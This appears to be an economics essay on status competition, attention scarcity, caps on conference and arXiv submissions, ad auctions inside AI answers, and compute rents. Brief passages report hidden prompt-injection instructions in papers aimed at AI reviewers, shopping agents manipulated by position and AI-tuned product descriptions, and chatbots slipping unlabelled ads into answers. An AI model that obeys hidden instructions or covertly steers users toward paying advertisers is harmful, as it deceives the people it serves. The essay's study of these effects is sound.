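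The Dutch Postcode Lottery provides evidence from real purchases. Each week it draws a postcode, which covers about 20 homes, and gives cash and a new BMW to ticket holders there. Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* that, among households without tickets, those next door to winners later spent more on cars than the others did. Because the draw is random, the winners' luck probably caused the difference. That doesn't prove rivalry, because people might learn from a neighbour's new car that it is a good model, an explanation Hopkins credits to the economist Larry Samuelson.

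An experiment with an Indonesian bank makes learning a less likely explanation. In *Status Goods* (2018), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues had the bank offer some well-off customers a platinum credit card and others the same benefits on a plain card. About 21% accepted the platinum card and 14% the plain one. Customers also used the platinum card more where other people would see it. So some people wanted the card's prestige, though most customers turned it down.

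In *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would pay for something whose only use was display. They put 224 participants at the University of Essex into groups of four. In each round, participants earned tokens worth 50p by moving sliders on a screen. They could spend the tokens on "decals", pictures of the laboratory's logo that disappeared when the round ended. Everyone then saw how many decals the others in their group had bought.

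In an average round, almost two thirds of participants bought nothing. When participants could later change their purchase after seeing what the others had bought, spending almost doubled. Among people who bought some decals without spending everything they had, spending rose roughly one for one with the group's average. When usernames were shown beside the purchases, spending was about a token higher in the first ten rounds, a difference that could be due to chance, but showing them helped keep spending up in later rounds.

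Someone who cared only about rank would buy one more decal than the next person down and keep the remaining tokens. Only about a third of purchases fitted this pattern, even after participants had seen what the others bought. Freer and colleagues found that the best-fitting model was one in which people compare themselves with each of the others, mind falling behind, and pay less attention to people who are very far ahead or behind. This supports the idea that people care more about the distance between themselves and others than about rank. It also suggests that a colleague's slightly better car may bother people more than a billionaire's yacht. But the paper is preliminary, and the students may have bought decals because they had little else to do in the laboratory.

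### Paying more because others can't buy

Part of a good's appeal may be that other people want it and can't have it. In Imas and Madarász (2024), *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, a buyer's offer is:

offer = own value + α × expected gap between the keenest excluded person's value and one's own

Here α measures the taste for having what others want, and the gap counts as zero if no excluded person wants the good more. Suppose a T-shirt is worth $3 to someone who expects the keenest excluded person to value it at $7. If α is 0.5, they will offer $5, which is $3 plus half the $4 gap.

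Imas and Madarász tested whether people will pay more for something when others are barred from buying it. The experiment involved 118 people and a T-shirt made for the laboratory. In some sessions, the experimenter rolled a die to choose who wouldn't be allowed to buy one. The people who still could were willing to pay a median of $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where everyone could buy. The number of shirts available to the remaining buyers hadn't fallen, so they weren't reacting to a shortage.

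A second experiment, with 274 participants, auctioned a single T-shirt in each session. Excluding people at random raised the average bid by about 78 cents, a large increase compared with the study's overall average bid of $1.41. Excluding those who had said they wanted the shirt least had a much weaker effect. The theory predicts this, because people gain no distinction from having a shirt that the excluded people don't want.

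Sellers could earn more by turning some bidders away, although having more bidders usually helps them. Imas and Madarász estimate from the bids that a group of six would bring in about $3.03 if everyone could bid and $4.14 if two of them couldn't. A seller of something that costs nothing to copy, such as software, could profit by refusing to serve some customers. The evidence comes from university volunteers bidding a few dollars, so it is a weak guide to how much people would pay for exclusive homes or AI services.

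### Taxing display

Displaying a car gains each of the two households 15, whatever the other does. A tax of more than 5 per car would raise the cost of display from 10 to more than 15, so neither would display one. The tax would raise no money, but each household would end with 15 instead of 5. With a tax of 4, both would still display cars, and each would end with 1, or with 5 if the government returned the revenue equally.

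The economist Robert Frank showed in 1985 that if people care about rank, they can all gain by cutting back together and keeping the same order. In *Luxury Fever* (1999), he proposed replacing the income tax with a progressive consumption tax. Each household would report its income and savings and pay tax on the difference, minus a large allowance, at rates that rise with spending. With a £30,000 allowance, a family that earned £90,000 and saved £20,000 would pay tax on £40,000. At a top rate of 100%, a rich family with £2 million to spend on an extension could build only £1 million worth. Its rich neighbours would have to build smaller too, so the extension would be just as impressive, and the government could spend the other £1 million on something else.

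An obvious objection is that the tax falls on everything people buy. It would discourage holidays, the least positional item in Solnick and Hemenway's survey, as much as showy cars. Frank prefers a general tax because a list of luxuries would invite lobbying over what belongs on it. The large allowance and rising rates concentrate the tax on big spenders, though not all big spending is for show.

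Exempting savings could also shift the race for status from spending to wealth. If magazines rank billionaires by their fortunes, a tax on yachts may give billionaires another reason to save more. They would then waste less on display, but large fortunes would grow faster and give their owners more power over other people.

Andrew Kashdan and Daniel Klein attacked Frank's case from a libertarian standpoint in *Assume the Positional* (2006). One version of this objection is that envy doesn't give people a right to limit what their neighbours buy. Frank argues that much of the harm has nothing to do with envy. Parents who want to send their children to an average school have to buy a house near one, so when other parents spend more on houses, they must too. A tax could slow that bidding, but it couldn't create more places at good schools.

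In Hopkins's model, reducing display may hurt the rich. If people dislike being behind but don't enjoy being ahead, the richest person's display harms everyone else but the richest person is not harmed by theirs. Hopkins compares the rich to a factory that pollutes a river from upstream and suffers none of the pollution. Making the factory pay helps everyone except its owner. If people also enjoy being ahead, the rich compete too, and the right reduction in display would benefit everyone. It might still be unpopular. Hopkins cites an experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) in which many people voted against a policy that would have made everybody better off.

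### Limits on display and cheap symbols

Schools that require a uniform ban one form of display for all pupils at once, so none loses status by complying. Pupils can still compete with shoes, phones and holiday photographs. Governments have tried similar rules for adults. Tudor England, for example, reserved some furs and silks for people of high rank. Such laws saved money partly by barring people of lower rank from competing, so they are a poor model for a society that wants people to be able to rise.

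Limits on expensive display also don't cover status signals that cost almost nothing. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) lists accents, slang and team colours among these. Cross and colleagues simulated a small society in which AI programs played people who shopped and then went on first dates. Demand for luxury goods rose and pushed up prices when the simulation included the dates, but prices stayed flat without them. The same thing happened with invented products. The programs bought even more when Cross and colleagues held prices fixed, so a high price wasn't what made the goods desirable.

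This suggests that people would find new symbols if AI made today's luxuries cheap. But the programs learned from human writing, which is full of stories about status, so the simulation may only reproduce what people have written about fashion. It is much weaker evidence than the Dutch lottery.

### Honours and separate hierarchies

A medal can confer rank without costing much to make. If judges award it for something useful, people compete by doing useful things, and the effort isn't wasted as it is with the two cars. Benny Moldovanu, Aner Sela and Xianwen Shi studied how to design such honours in *Contests for Status* (2007). In their model, organisers sort people into categories by performance, and each person's status is:

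status = number of people in lower categories − number of people in higher categories

Suppose a hospital gives one of its ten volunteers a gold badge, three a silver badge and six a bronze one. If a badge's status value is the number of volunteers ranked below its holder minus the number ranked above, the gold badge is worth 9, each silver badge 5 and each bronze badge −4. The total is 9 + 15 − 24 = 0, and it would be zero however the hospital divided the badges. Badges can make the volunteers work harder, which helps the patients, but the volunteers as a group put in the extra effort without gaining any status.

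Moldovanu, Sela and Shi prove that an organiser who wants the most effort should always put exactly one person in the top category. For many distributions of ability, the organiser should also give everyone else a separate rank. A hospital that wanted to protect its volunteers' free time as well as help its patients might choose fewer categories, since volunteers would have no reason to compete for rank if they all received the same badge.

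Honours that people can't buy may still reward those who have time to lobby the judges or know what impresses them. Judges can also measure useful work badly. If they count the hours volunteers work, for example, some volunteers will stay late with nothing to do.

Another remedy is to have many hierarchies, so that more people can rank near the top of one they care about. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the best hope of avoiding wide differences in self-esteem is for people to disagree about which qualities matter. Suppose one of the two households cares most about gardening and the other about singing, and each values coming first in its favourite activity at 20 and in the other at 10. If the gardeners win at gardening and the singers at singing, their ranks are worth 40 in total, compared with 30 in the original race.

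Separate hierarchies work less well when people also rank the hierarchies against each other. The best player in a village chess club knows that grandmasters are better. Social media makes such comparisons harder to avoid, although Freer and colleagues' results suggest that very distant rivals matter less. AI could help by giving people more free time for clubs and competitions. It could also outperform every human competitor, but people still play in human chess tournaments long after computers overtook the world champion. High rank among human players remains just as scarce in contests that exclude machines.

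### Selling rank

The two households could bid money for the top rank instead of buying cars. If the town auctions the rank and splits the proceeds between them, the price rises to 30. The winner gets a rank worth 30, pays 30 and gets 15 back. The loser also gets 15. Both end with 15, as they would if both had held back, because the money only changes hands and no steel or labour is used up on cars.

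Luxury goods already work partly like this. If a handbag costs £200 to make and sells for £5,000, the buyer's display uses up only £200 of resources, and the other £4,800 goes to the seller. In *Diamonds Are a Government's Best Friend* (1987), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that the government could collect this kind of markup without making buyers worse off. Suppose people value a diamond only because it cost £1,000. If half the price is tax, they get a smaller stone that is just as prestigious, and the public gets £500. A buyer who likes large stones for their own sake would be worse off.

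Selling a rank can also destroy what makes it desirable, as with the auctioned bravery medal. If selling the top rank cut its value to the households from 30 to 12, the price would fall to 12 and each would end with 6. In this example, a sale leaves the households better off than the race of cars only if the rank keeps more than a third of its value.

James I of England began selling the title of baronet in 1611 for £1,095. The historian Lawrence Stone, in *The Inflation of Honours* (1958), describes how titles lost value as the Crown sold more of them. This case doesn't clearly separate the harm of selling too many titles from the harm of selling them at all. A strict limit might have protected the price, but each extra sale brought the Crown money at once, while the loss of prestige fell mostly on people who already had titles.

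Some honours keep their value when they are sold because people admire the payment itself. A donor who gives £10 million to a hospital and gets a wing named after them has openly bought status, but the gift does show generosity, or at least a willingness to give up the money. Selling probably does the most damage to honours that are supposed to show something money can't prove, such as courage or scholarship.

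### Human making as a status symbol

If machines can make nearly everything, proof that a person made something might become a mark of distinction. On this view, people will value human work partly because others can't have it. Imas's wider argument about human services doesn't depend on this claim, since a patient may want a human nurse without wanting to impress anyone.

Imas reports an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-generated art by 21%. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, note that Mandel and Imas also found that even slight AI involvement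 lowers the value of a work by a surprising amount.

People often can't see the difference they are paying for. For one study, researchers mixed 14 little-known pictures by Gauguin, Warhol and other artists with 14 AI imitations of their styles. People generally couldn't tell which were which, according to Columbia Business School. Yet *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that they valued images more when the label said a human had made them, and valued human work less even if AI had only helped.

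People may not act on what they say about AI work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) ran an experiment with 654 people who read part of a short story written by AI. Some believed that a human had written it. Those who knew that AI had written it rated the story lower, but they gave up as much money and time as the others to read the ending. Afterwards, almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for an AI story, according to a summary on WordDisk. A story that anyone can read is a poor status symbol, so this result doesn't contradict the one on art prints. But it suggests that most of the dislike of AI work won't lead to higher prices for human work.

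An online image market provides similar evidence. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared sales before and after the market began allowing labelled AI images. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they concluded that AI images substitute for human-made ones. Someone who needs a picture for a brochure has little reason to pay for a human artist's name.

McGurk and Khachaturov distinguish a premium for human work from a *Veblen effect*, in which a higher price itself makes more people want the good. They predict that human work will show Veblen effects in some markets but say nobody has yet documented one systematically. Researchers could test for one directly by offering the same human-made print at several prices and checking whether demand ever rose with the price.

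Any premium gives sellers a reason to lie about who made their goods. Digital records can show how someone edited a file and whether they used AI, but not whether a person's judgement shaped the work. Watching artists work would provide better proof, but McGurk and Khachaturov warn that this could become surveillance. If one website controlled certification, it could keep most of the premium, and artists who left would lose their record of authenticity.

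They also expect the market for such work to support few workers and have mostly rich buyers. Human-made work may not stay scarce. If AI took over most jobs, millions of people would have time to make pots and write songs, and a handmade mug would be no rarer than it is now. It would be a status symbol only if it came from one of the few potters whose work everyone wanted, and those potters would first have to get noticed.

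## Rationing human attention

Getting noticed uses up other people's time, and cheap production doesn't give anyone more of it. The economist Herbert Simon made this point in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). He compared information to rabbits, which eat up the lettuce as they multiply. Information uses up attention in the same way, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Economics of information overload thoughts from Herb Simon*, 2015).

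Simon told friends to count their reading time as part of the price of a newspaper. A £3 paper that takes an hour to read costs £23 to someone who values an hour at £20. Making the paper free would save that reader only £3.

AI makes many more messages worth sending. A seller will write to strangers if:

chance of a sale × profit from a sale > cost of one message

Suppose a seller messages strangers, and each sale brings in £50. If a person writes each message and that costs £5, at least one stranger in ten has to buy for the seller to break even. If AI writes and sends them for 1p each, one in 5,000 is enough. A seller who persuades one in 4,000 spends £40 on messages for each sale and keeps £10. If each message takes 30 seconds to read and the readers' time is worth £12 an hour, they lose £400 worth of time for every £10 the seller makes.

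Messages also become less informative when they take little effort to write. A long personal letter to a councillor used to show that somebody cared enough about the matter to spend an evening on it. Now 300 such letters may come from 300 worried residents or from one person with a chatbot.

### Who collects the rent on attention

Readers own their attention, since only they can give it. Platforms such as search engines and social networks direct it by deciding what readers see. Advertisers usually buy it from these platforms, which therefore collect most of the scarcity rent, while readers get free services rather than money.

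Free services funded by advertising can be valuable to their users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes advertising as one of the ways the company pays for the free version of ChatGPT, its AI assistant. At the end of August 2026, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, so most of them probably got far more value from the assistant than advertisers paid to reach them.

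### A search-advertising auction

Search engines usually charge advertisers only when someone clicks. They rank ads by the bid for each click multiplied by the share of people they expect to click. Suppose two shops want the one advertising space beside a search for running shoes:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Expected click rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports chain | £4 | 5% | 0.20 |
| Local shop | £3 | 8% | 0.24 |

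The local shop wins despite its lower bid. It pays the lowest price that would have kept its place, which is 0.20 ÷ 0.08 = £2.50 a click. The search engine expects to earn 20p each time it shows the ad. If it had ranked the shops by bid alone, the chain would have won and paid £3 a click, or an expected 15p a showing.

When there are several spaces, each advertiser pays just enough to stay above the next one down. Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz showed in 2007 that honest bidding may not be the best strategy in this case. Suppose the top space brings 100 clicks and the second brings 90, and three advertisers with equal click rates value a click at £10, £6 and £2. If all three bid honestly, the first advertiser wins the top space, pays £6 a click and gains £400. If it bid £5 instead, it would drop to the second space, pay £2 a click and gain £720.

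The score measures what advertisers gain, so an ad can win even if it does nothing for the person searching. For example, an expensive lender may earn more from each click than a cheap one because its customers pay more, and so can outbid it. A charity that gives free debt advice earns nothing from a click. The click rate does reflect readers' interest, but people also click on misleading ads.

A search engine could add the average benefit to the reader, in pounds per showing, to each ad's score. If the chain's shoes fit better, so that its ad is worth 10p to the reader on average and the local shop's ad leaves the reader 2p worse off, the scores become 0.30 and 0.22 and the chain wins. But nobody bids on the reader's behalf, so the search engine would have to estimate the benefit itself. It has some reason to try, because people who see too many bad ads may go elsewhere. That reason is weaker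 where people have few alternatives, and US courts have found that Google illegally held monopolies in search and in parts of the advertising market.

### Making senders pay the reader

Readers could instead collect the money themselves. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006), Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed the *attention bond*, a deposit that a stranger must put down before a message arrives. After opening the message, the reader either keeps the deposit or lets it go back to the sender. People on the reader's contact list pay nothing.

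With a £1 bond, a seller who persuades one person in 4,000 could lose almost £4,000 for each £50 sale, and would stop. An old school friend who had changed address would expect to get the pound back.

Loder and colleagues showed that a bond sometimes works better than a perfect filter. Suppose a message is worth £3 to the sender, and reading it takes £1 worth of the recipient's time. A perfect filter that protects the recipient would block it. If the recipient instead keeps a £1.50 bond, the sender still gains £1.50 and the recipient gains 50p. A bond also uses the sender's knowledge, since people who send junk usually know it's junk, while a real filter has to guess from the text.

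Readers may keep every deposit, even for useful messages. The bond then becomes a fee, and a charity or a stranger with a good tip may decide not to write. Bonds also favour rich senders. Someone applying for 200 jobs would need £1,000 if each employer required a £5 deposit, and a lobbyist could reach a member of parliament more easily than a constituent. Some people would open accounts only to collect deposits from careless senders. Email providers mostly rely on filters, which don't require senders and readers to share a payment system.

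### Two papers a month

In academic publishing, much of the attention is unpaid. Researchers check each other's papers for free, and Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that students and junior academics do much of this work. The online archive arXiv, where scientists post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal, relies on volunteer moderators to turn away poor ones. It received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. It also received almost 9,000 support requests in September 2026.

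On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, with at most three under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time by sending many poor papers, so other people's papers could wait for days or weeks. Gault (2026) reports his statement and arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope".

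Submissions still rose after the author cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, compared with an average rise of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. Submissions vary with the academic calendar, so one month can't show what would have happened without the cap.

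A cap only stops people who would have exceeded it. Suppose 10,000 people want to post one paper each and 500 want to post ten each. A limit of two per person would cut the total from 15,000 papers to 11,000. But arXiv's limit applies to whoever submits the paper, and the astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large teams to get around it by having different members submit. If each of the 500 had four co-authors who could each submit two of the ten papers, all 15,000 would still be posted.

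Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap limits the flow of science to what volunteers have time to moderate, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory might produce a sound result every week, and even rejected papers count towards the limit. The cap does unfairly treat careful and careless authors alike, but lifting it wouldn't add moderators. Papers would wait longer instead, with careful authors queued behind careless ones. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

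Penalties are fairer to honest authors. According to CERN Courier, arXiv began imposing one-year bans in May 2026 on people who submit careless AI-written papers, and afterwards it may ask them to get work through peer review first, typically three papers. But moderators still have to spend time reading a paper closely enough to prove the offence.

### Five papers and a video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027 it limited each author to five submissions. STOC justified the limit in *Explaining the New Policies* by arguing that AI now lets people solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and STOC lists 1,665. The limit may have prevented an even larger number, but it probably had less effect than the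 organisers hoped, because few people write more than five papers for one conference.

STOC also requires authors to post every paper on arXiv before its deadline of 2 November, which may have added to arXiv's October record.

Authors must also record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. They can use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must appear and speak. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, but don't require them to watch it. The video takes far more of the author's time than the reader's, whereas AI has had the opposite effect on writing. It tests effort, and a program can't easily take the test for an author, although the author could still read out a script that AI wrote. The requirement also favours confident English speakers.

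A small example shows when a cap on submissions works. Suppose a conference receives 200 papers, but its reviewers have time to read only 100. Eighty people submit one paper each, and half of those papers are good. Ten others use AI to write 12 papers each, and two of each person's 12 are good.

| Method | Papers read | Good papers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Cap of two, authors can't tell which are good | 100 | about 43 |
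| Cap of two, authors send their best | 100 | 60 |
| AI screening that keeps nine in ten good papers | 100 | 54 |

The cap forces authors to choose among their papers, so, like an attention bond, it works best when they know which are good. It would have no effect if the same 200 papers came from 200 different people.

### Paying with reviews, money or luck

The main conferences on language technology have this problem. They share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, which received about 17,000 papers in May 2026. Authors with no publication record sent 38% of them, and most of the authors whose papers came without a reviewer submitted only one paper. The service's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) gives this as the reason for not letting newcomers submit even one paper without providing a reviewer.

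Under the new policy, each paper must name a qualified person who will review other papers. One person can cover two papers, which may mean writing ten reviews. Papers that don't name a reviewer enter a lottery for the remaining review capacity. If 600 such papers compete for 150 places, each has a one in four chance.

Requiring authors to review replaces the attention that their papers use. It also favors wealthy authors much less than a fee does, since a professor in Lagos and one in London can both offer ten reviews. But newcomers rarely qualify as reviewers. Someone outside the author team may take on a paper's reviewing duty if they vouch for the paper, though a student in a well-known laboratory will find such a sponsor more easily than an equally good student who knows nobody. The service is widening its definition of a qualified reviewer and planning a mentoring scheme. CVPR, a large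 computer vision conference, is easier for newcomers because it allows each author one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors.

A submission fee is a simpler way to ration reviewers' attention. Suppose acceptance at a conference is worth £1,000 to an author, and a good paper has a 50% chance of acceptance and a poor one 5%. Submitting the good paper is then worth £500 on average and submitting the poor one £50, so a £100 fee deters only the poor submission. This assumes that authors can tell good papers from poor ones and that £100 means the same to everyone.

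The artificial intelligence conference IJCAI-ECAI set a fee of $100 a paper for 2026 and promised to spend the proceeds on its reviewers (IJCAI-ECAI, *Primary Paper Initiative*, 2025). A paper is free if none of its authors appears on another submission. This protects a student working alone, but not one whose supervisor co-authors both the student's paper and another submission.

Organisers can also consider every submission but spend less time on some of them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had more than 35,000 applications for medical research funding waiting for one round of decisions in September 2026. Its panels now discuss 30% to 35% of applications in most meetings, down from about half, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Three reviewers still write comments on every application, and the panels can recommend those in the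 middle third for funding without discussing them. This takes much more work than a lottery, but it gives every applicant some expert attention.

More reviewers would help too. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people when submissions doubled to nearly 29,000, Verma reports. But the extra reviewing takes time from those people's own research, and submissions can grow faster than conferences can recruit reviewers. Another AI conference, ICLR, had 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before.

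### Letting AI do the first reading

An AI screener can read everything, so it seems to remove the need for rationing. In September 2026 the organisers of a cybersecurity research call funded by the public body UK Research and Innovation used AI to reject half of the proposals before any human saw them. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) describes the dismay this caused.

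An accurate screener beats a lottery, as in the table. But a screener that undervalues unusual proposals may reject the same applicant every time, while someone who loses a lottery this year has the same chance as everyone else next year. Applicants will also learn to write for the software. CVPR already bans hiding instructions to an AI inside a paper, known as prompt injection.

The best experimental evidence concerns AI that helps human reviewers instead of replacing them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a trial at ICML, a machine learning conference with more than 24,000 papers. The organisers randomly assigned reviewers to a group that was banned from using AI or one that was allowed limited help from it. The rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions, and reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer where AI was allowed. But in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the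 reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, which makes the two groups more alike and could hide part of the effect. The trial is also not evidence for letting AI reject papers on its own.

Authors can use AI to check their work before anyone else has to read it. Google has offered people submitting to several conferences automatic feedback that reviewers don't see. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). Correcting such mistakes before submission saves reviewers time, but they lose time if the tool mostly makes weak papers look better. A survey of authors can't show which happens more.

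### Advertising in AI assistants

People who ask an AI assistant instead of a search engine often see one answer rather than a page of links, which leaves fewer places to advertise. OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there, and the company was extending ads to 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several advertising agencies complained in August that the ads weren't performing.

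ChatGPT's ad system uses a language model to work out what a person wants from the conversation, including earlier messages, and then runs an auction among suitable ads (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). If someone planning a new kitchen has described the room, the budget and the deadline, an ad based on those details could be much more useful than one based on the word "kitchen". Ads based on conversations could also be better at exploiting people who have told the assistant about debts or an illness.

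OpenAI uses separate systems to choose ads and to write ChatGPT's answers, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains. A fault in the advertising service therefore doesn't delay a reply. This should also make it harder for an advertiser to buy a favourable sentence in the answer. Outside companies can now take advertisers' bids, but OpenAI still decides which ads appear and where, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026).

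### Auctions for AI-written answers

Researchers have also designed auctions in which advertisers do influence the text. A language model writes one *token* at a time, a word or part of a word, by giving each possible token a probability. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), Paul Dütting and colleagues imagine that each advertiser has its own model and bids for influence over a shared text. One of their rules averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids:

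probability of a token = (b₁p₁ + b₂p₂) ÷ (b₁ + b₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the two bids, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models assign to the token. Suppose a resort bids 2 and an airline bids 1 for an advertisement they will share. If the probability that the next word is "beach" is 60% under the resort's model and 15% under the airline's, it is 45% in the shared text. If the resort raised its bid to 5, the probability would be 52.5%.

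MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi and colleagues proposed a coarser method in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024). For each section of an answer, the system picks an ad at random, with each ad's chances depending on its bid and relevance. If the chances were proportional to the two shoe shops' scores, the local shop would appear in about 55% of answers and the chain in 45%.

Neither formula includes the reader's own gain, though relevance is a partial proxy for it. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024), by Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken, comes closer to including it. Its auction subtracts a penalty that grows as the answer moves away from what the model would have written without any advertisers. The platform sets the size of the penalty, and a larger one protects readers more but earns less money.

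Readers may not notice ads in a chatbot's answers. Brian Tang and colleagues tested this with 179 people in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), using chatbots that sometimes included ads in their answers. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly, but found the practice manipulative once they knew about it. Search companies have learned that users leave when results get worse, but a chatbot company gets no such warning if its users like the worse answers.

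### Agents that read and choose

If AI agents did the reading, messages that are easy to send would waste much less human time. Simon's test for any such system is whether it takes in more than it passes on, which *Information and Attention* sums up as "Listen and Think More, Talk Less". Suppose someone gets 200 messages a day and each takes 30 seconds to read, for a total of 100 minutes. If an agent writes a summary of each that takes ten seconds to read, the person still spends 33 minutes reading. If the agent shows only the five most important messages, reading them takes two and a half minutes, but the person has to trust the agent's choice.

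Sellers would then try to persuade the agent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models as shoppers in a mock online store, varying the products' positions, prices and labels. Position strongly affected what the models bought, even though an agent can read a whole page as easily as the first line. Different models favoured different positions. The models avoided products labelled as sponsored and preferred those the store endorsed. A product's sales could rise substantially when another AI made small changes to its description to suit the shopping models.

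Researchers at Microsoft found another bias in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times more valuable to a business than a better product. Both experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may choose more carefully. But if the bias persists, businesses will spend money to answer a fraction of a second sooner, which doesn't help customers.

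These results suggest that agents may not end the competition for the top place, even though their attention is abundant. Agents also change who controls that place. When a person asks an assistant to choose a hotel, the company behind it acts as both platform and adviser. If hotels pay that company, it earns more when its assistant is easier to influence. People could avoid this conflict by paying for an agent that takes no money from sellers, but those who couldn't afford one would have to rely on an assistant funded by the businesses it is supposed to judge.

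## Who gets access to frontier AI

A tenant who pays for a better AI model gets clearer advice about a lease, and may also get a lower rent if the landlord's AI agent is weaker. More compute can give everyone clearer advice, but it can't give everyone a stronger agent than the other side's.

### When compute stops earning a rent

Song shows that even a fixed stock of compute can stop earning a scarcity rent. In one version of the model, companies make the automated good from compute and the general resource together, and better software lets them make more from the same inputs. Suppose people want a fixed amount of AI output, X, and there are K units of compute. If compute and the resource matter equally in production, the total rent on compute is:

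rent = (X ÷ (A√K))²

A is again the productivity of the machines. If X and K are both 100, the rent is 100 when A is 1 and 1 when A is 10. An extra chip is valuable because it saves some of the general resource, and with better software very little of that resource is needed in the first place.

Owners of compute keep their rent if compute puts a hard limit on output. Suppose a data centre can produce at most 1,000 answers a minute and can sell them all at 10p each. If electricity and other costs fall from 4p an answer to 1p, the price stays at 10p because the data centre can't produce more answers. The owner's rent rises from £60 a minute to £90. In Song's simulations, higher productivity raised compute rent from 445.50 to 606.53 when compute capped output, but cut it from 64.28 to almost nothing when compute was one input among others.

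Real data centres fall in between, because better software raises the cap by getting more answers from the same chips. Once other costs are negligible, a higher cap raises compute rents if people quickly find new uses for AI and lowers them if people tire of it. Strong demand for AI therefore supports compute rents, although it holds down land rents in Song's model.

### Chip rents and token prices in 2026

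Chips were still scarce in December 2026, though the shortage may have begun to ease. Early in the year, *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described a run on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and a 40% rise in rents for Nvidia's H100. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) cites figures from the data company Ornn showing that the newer B200 rented for $8.92 an hour by early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis found a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62.

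Other reports from the same weeks describe falling prices for renting chips. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips, and SpaceX offered them to others at about 23% below the going rate. Two articles in The Information also describe excess supply. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some developers had rented more than they needed.

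SpaceX's reduced price was still higher than both B200 averages. It roughly matched what SpaceX charged its largest customers, so the cut may mostly have removed a premium that small customers had been paying.

Much of this capacity changes hands through private contracts. SpaceX rented a whole data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month after struggling to connect it to its other sites, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. SpaceX makes its own AI model, Grok, so it was renting chips to a competitor. Such deals move chips to companies that can earn more from them, but universities can't afford to compete at these prices.

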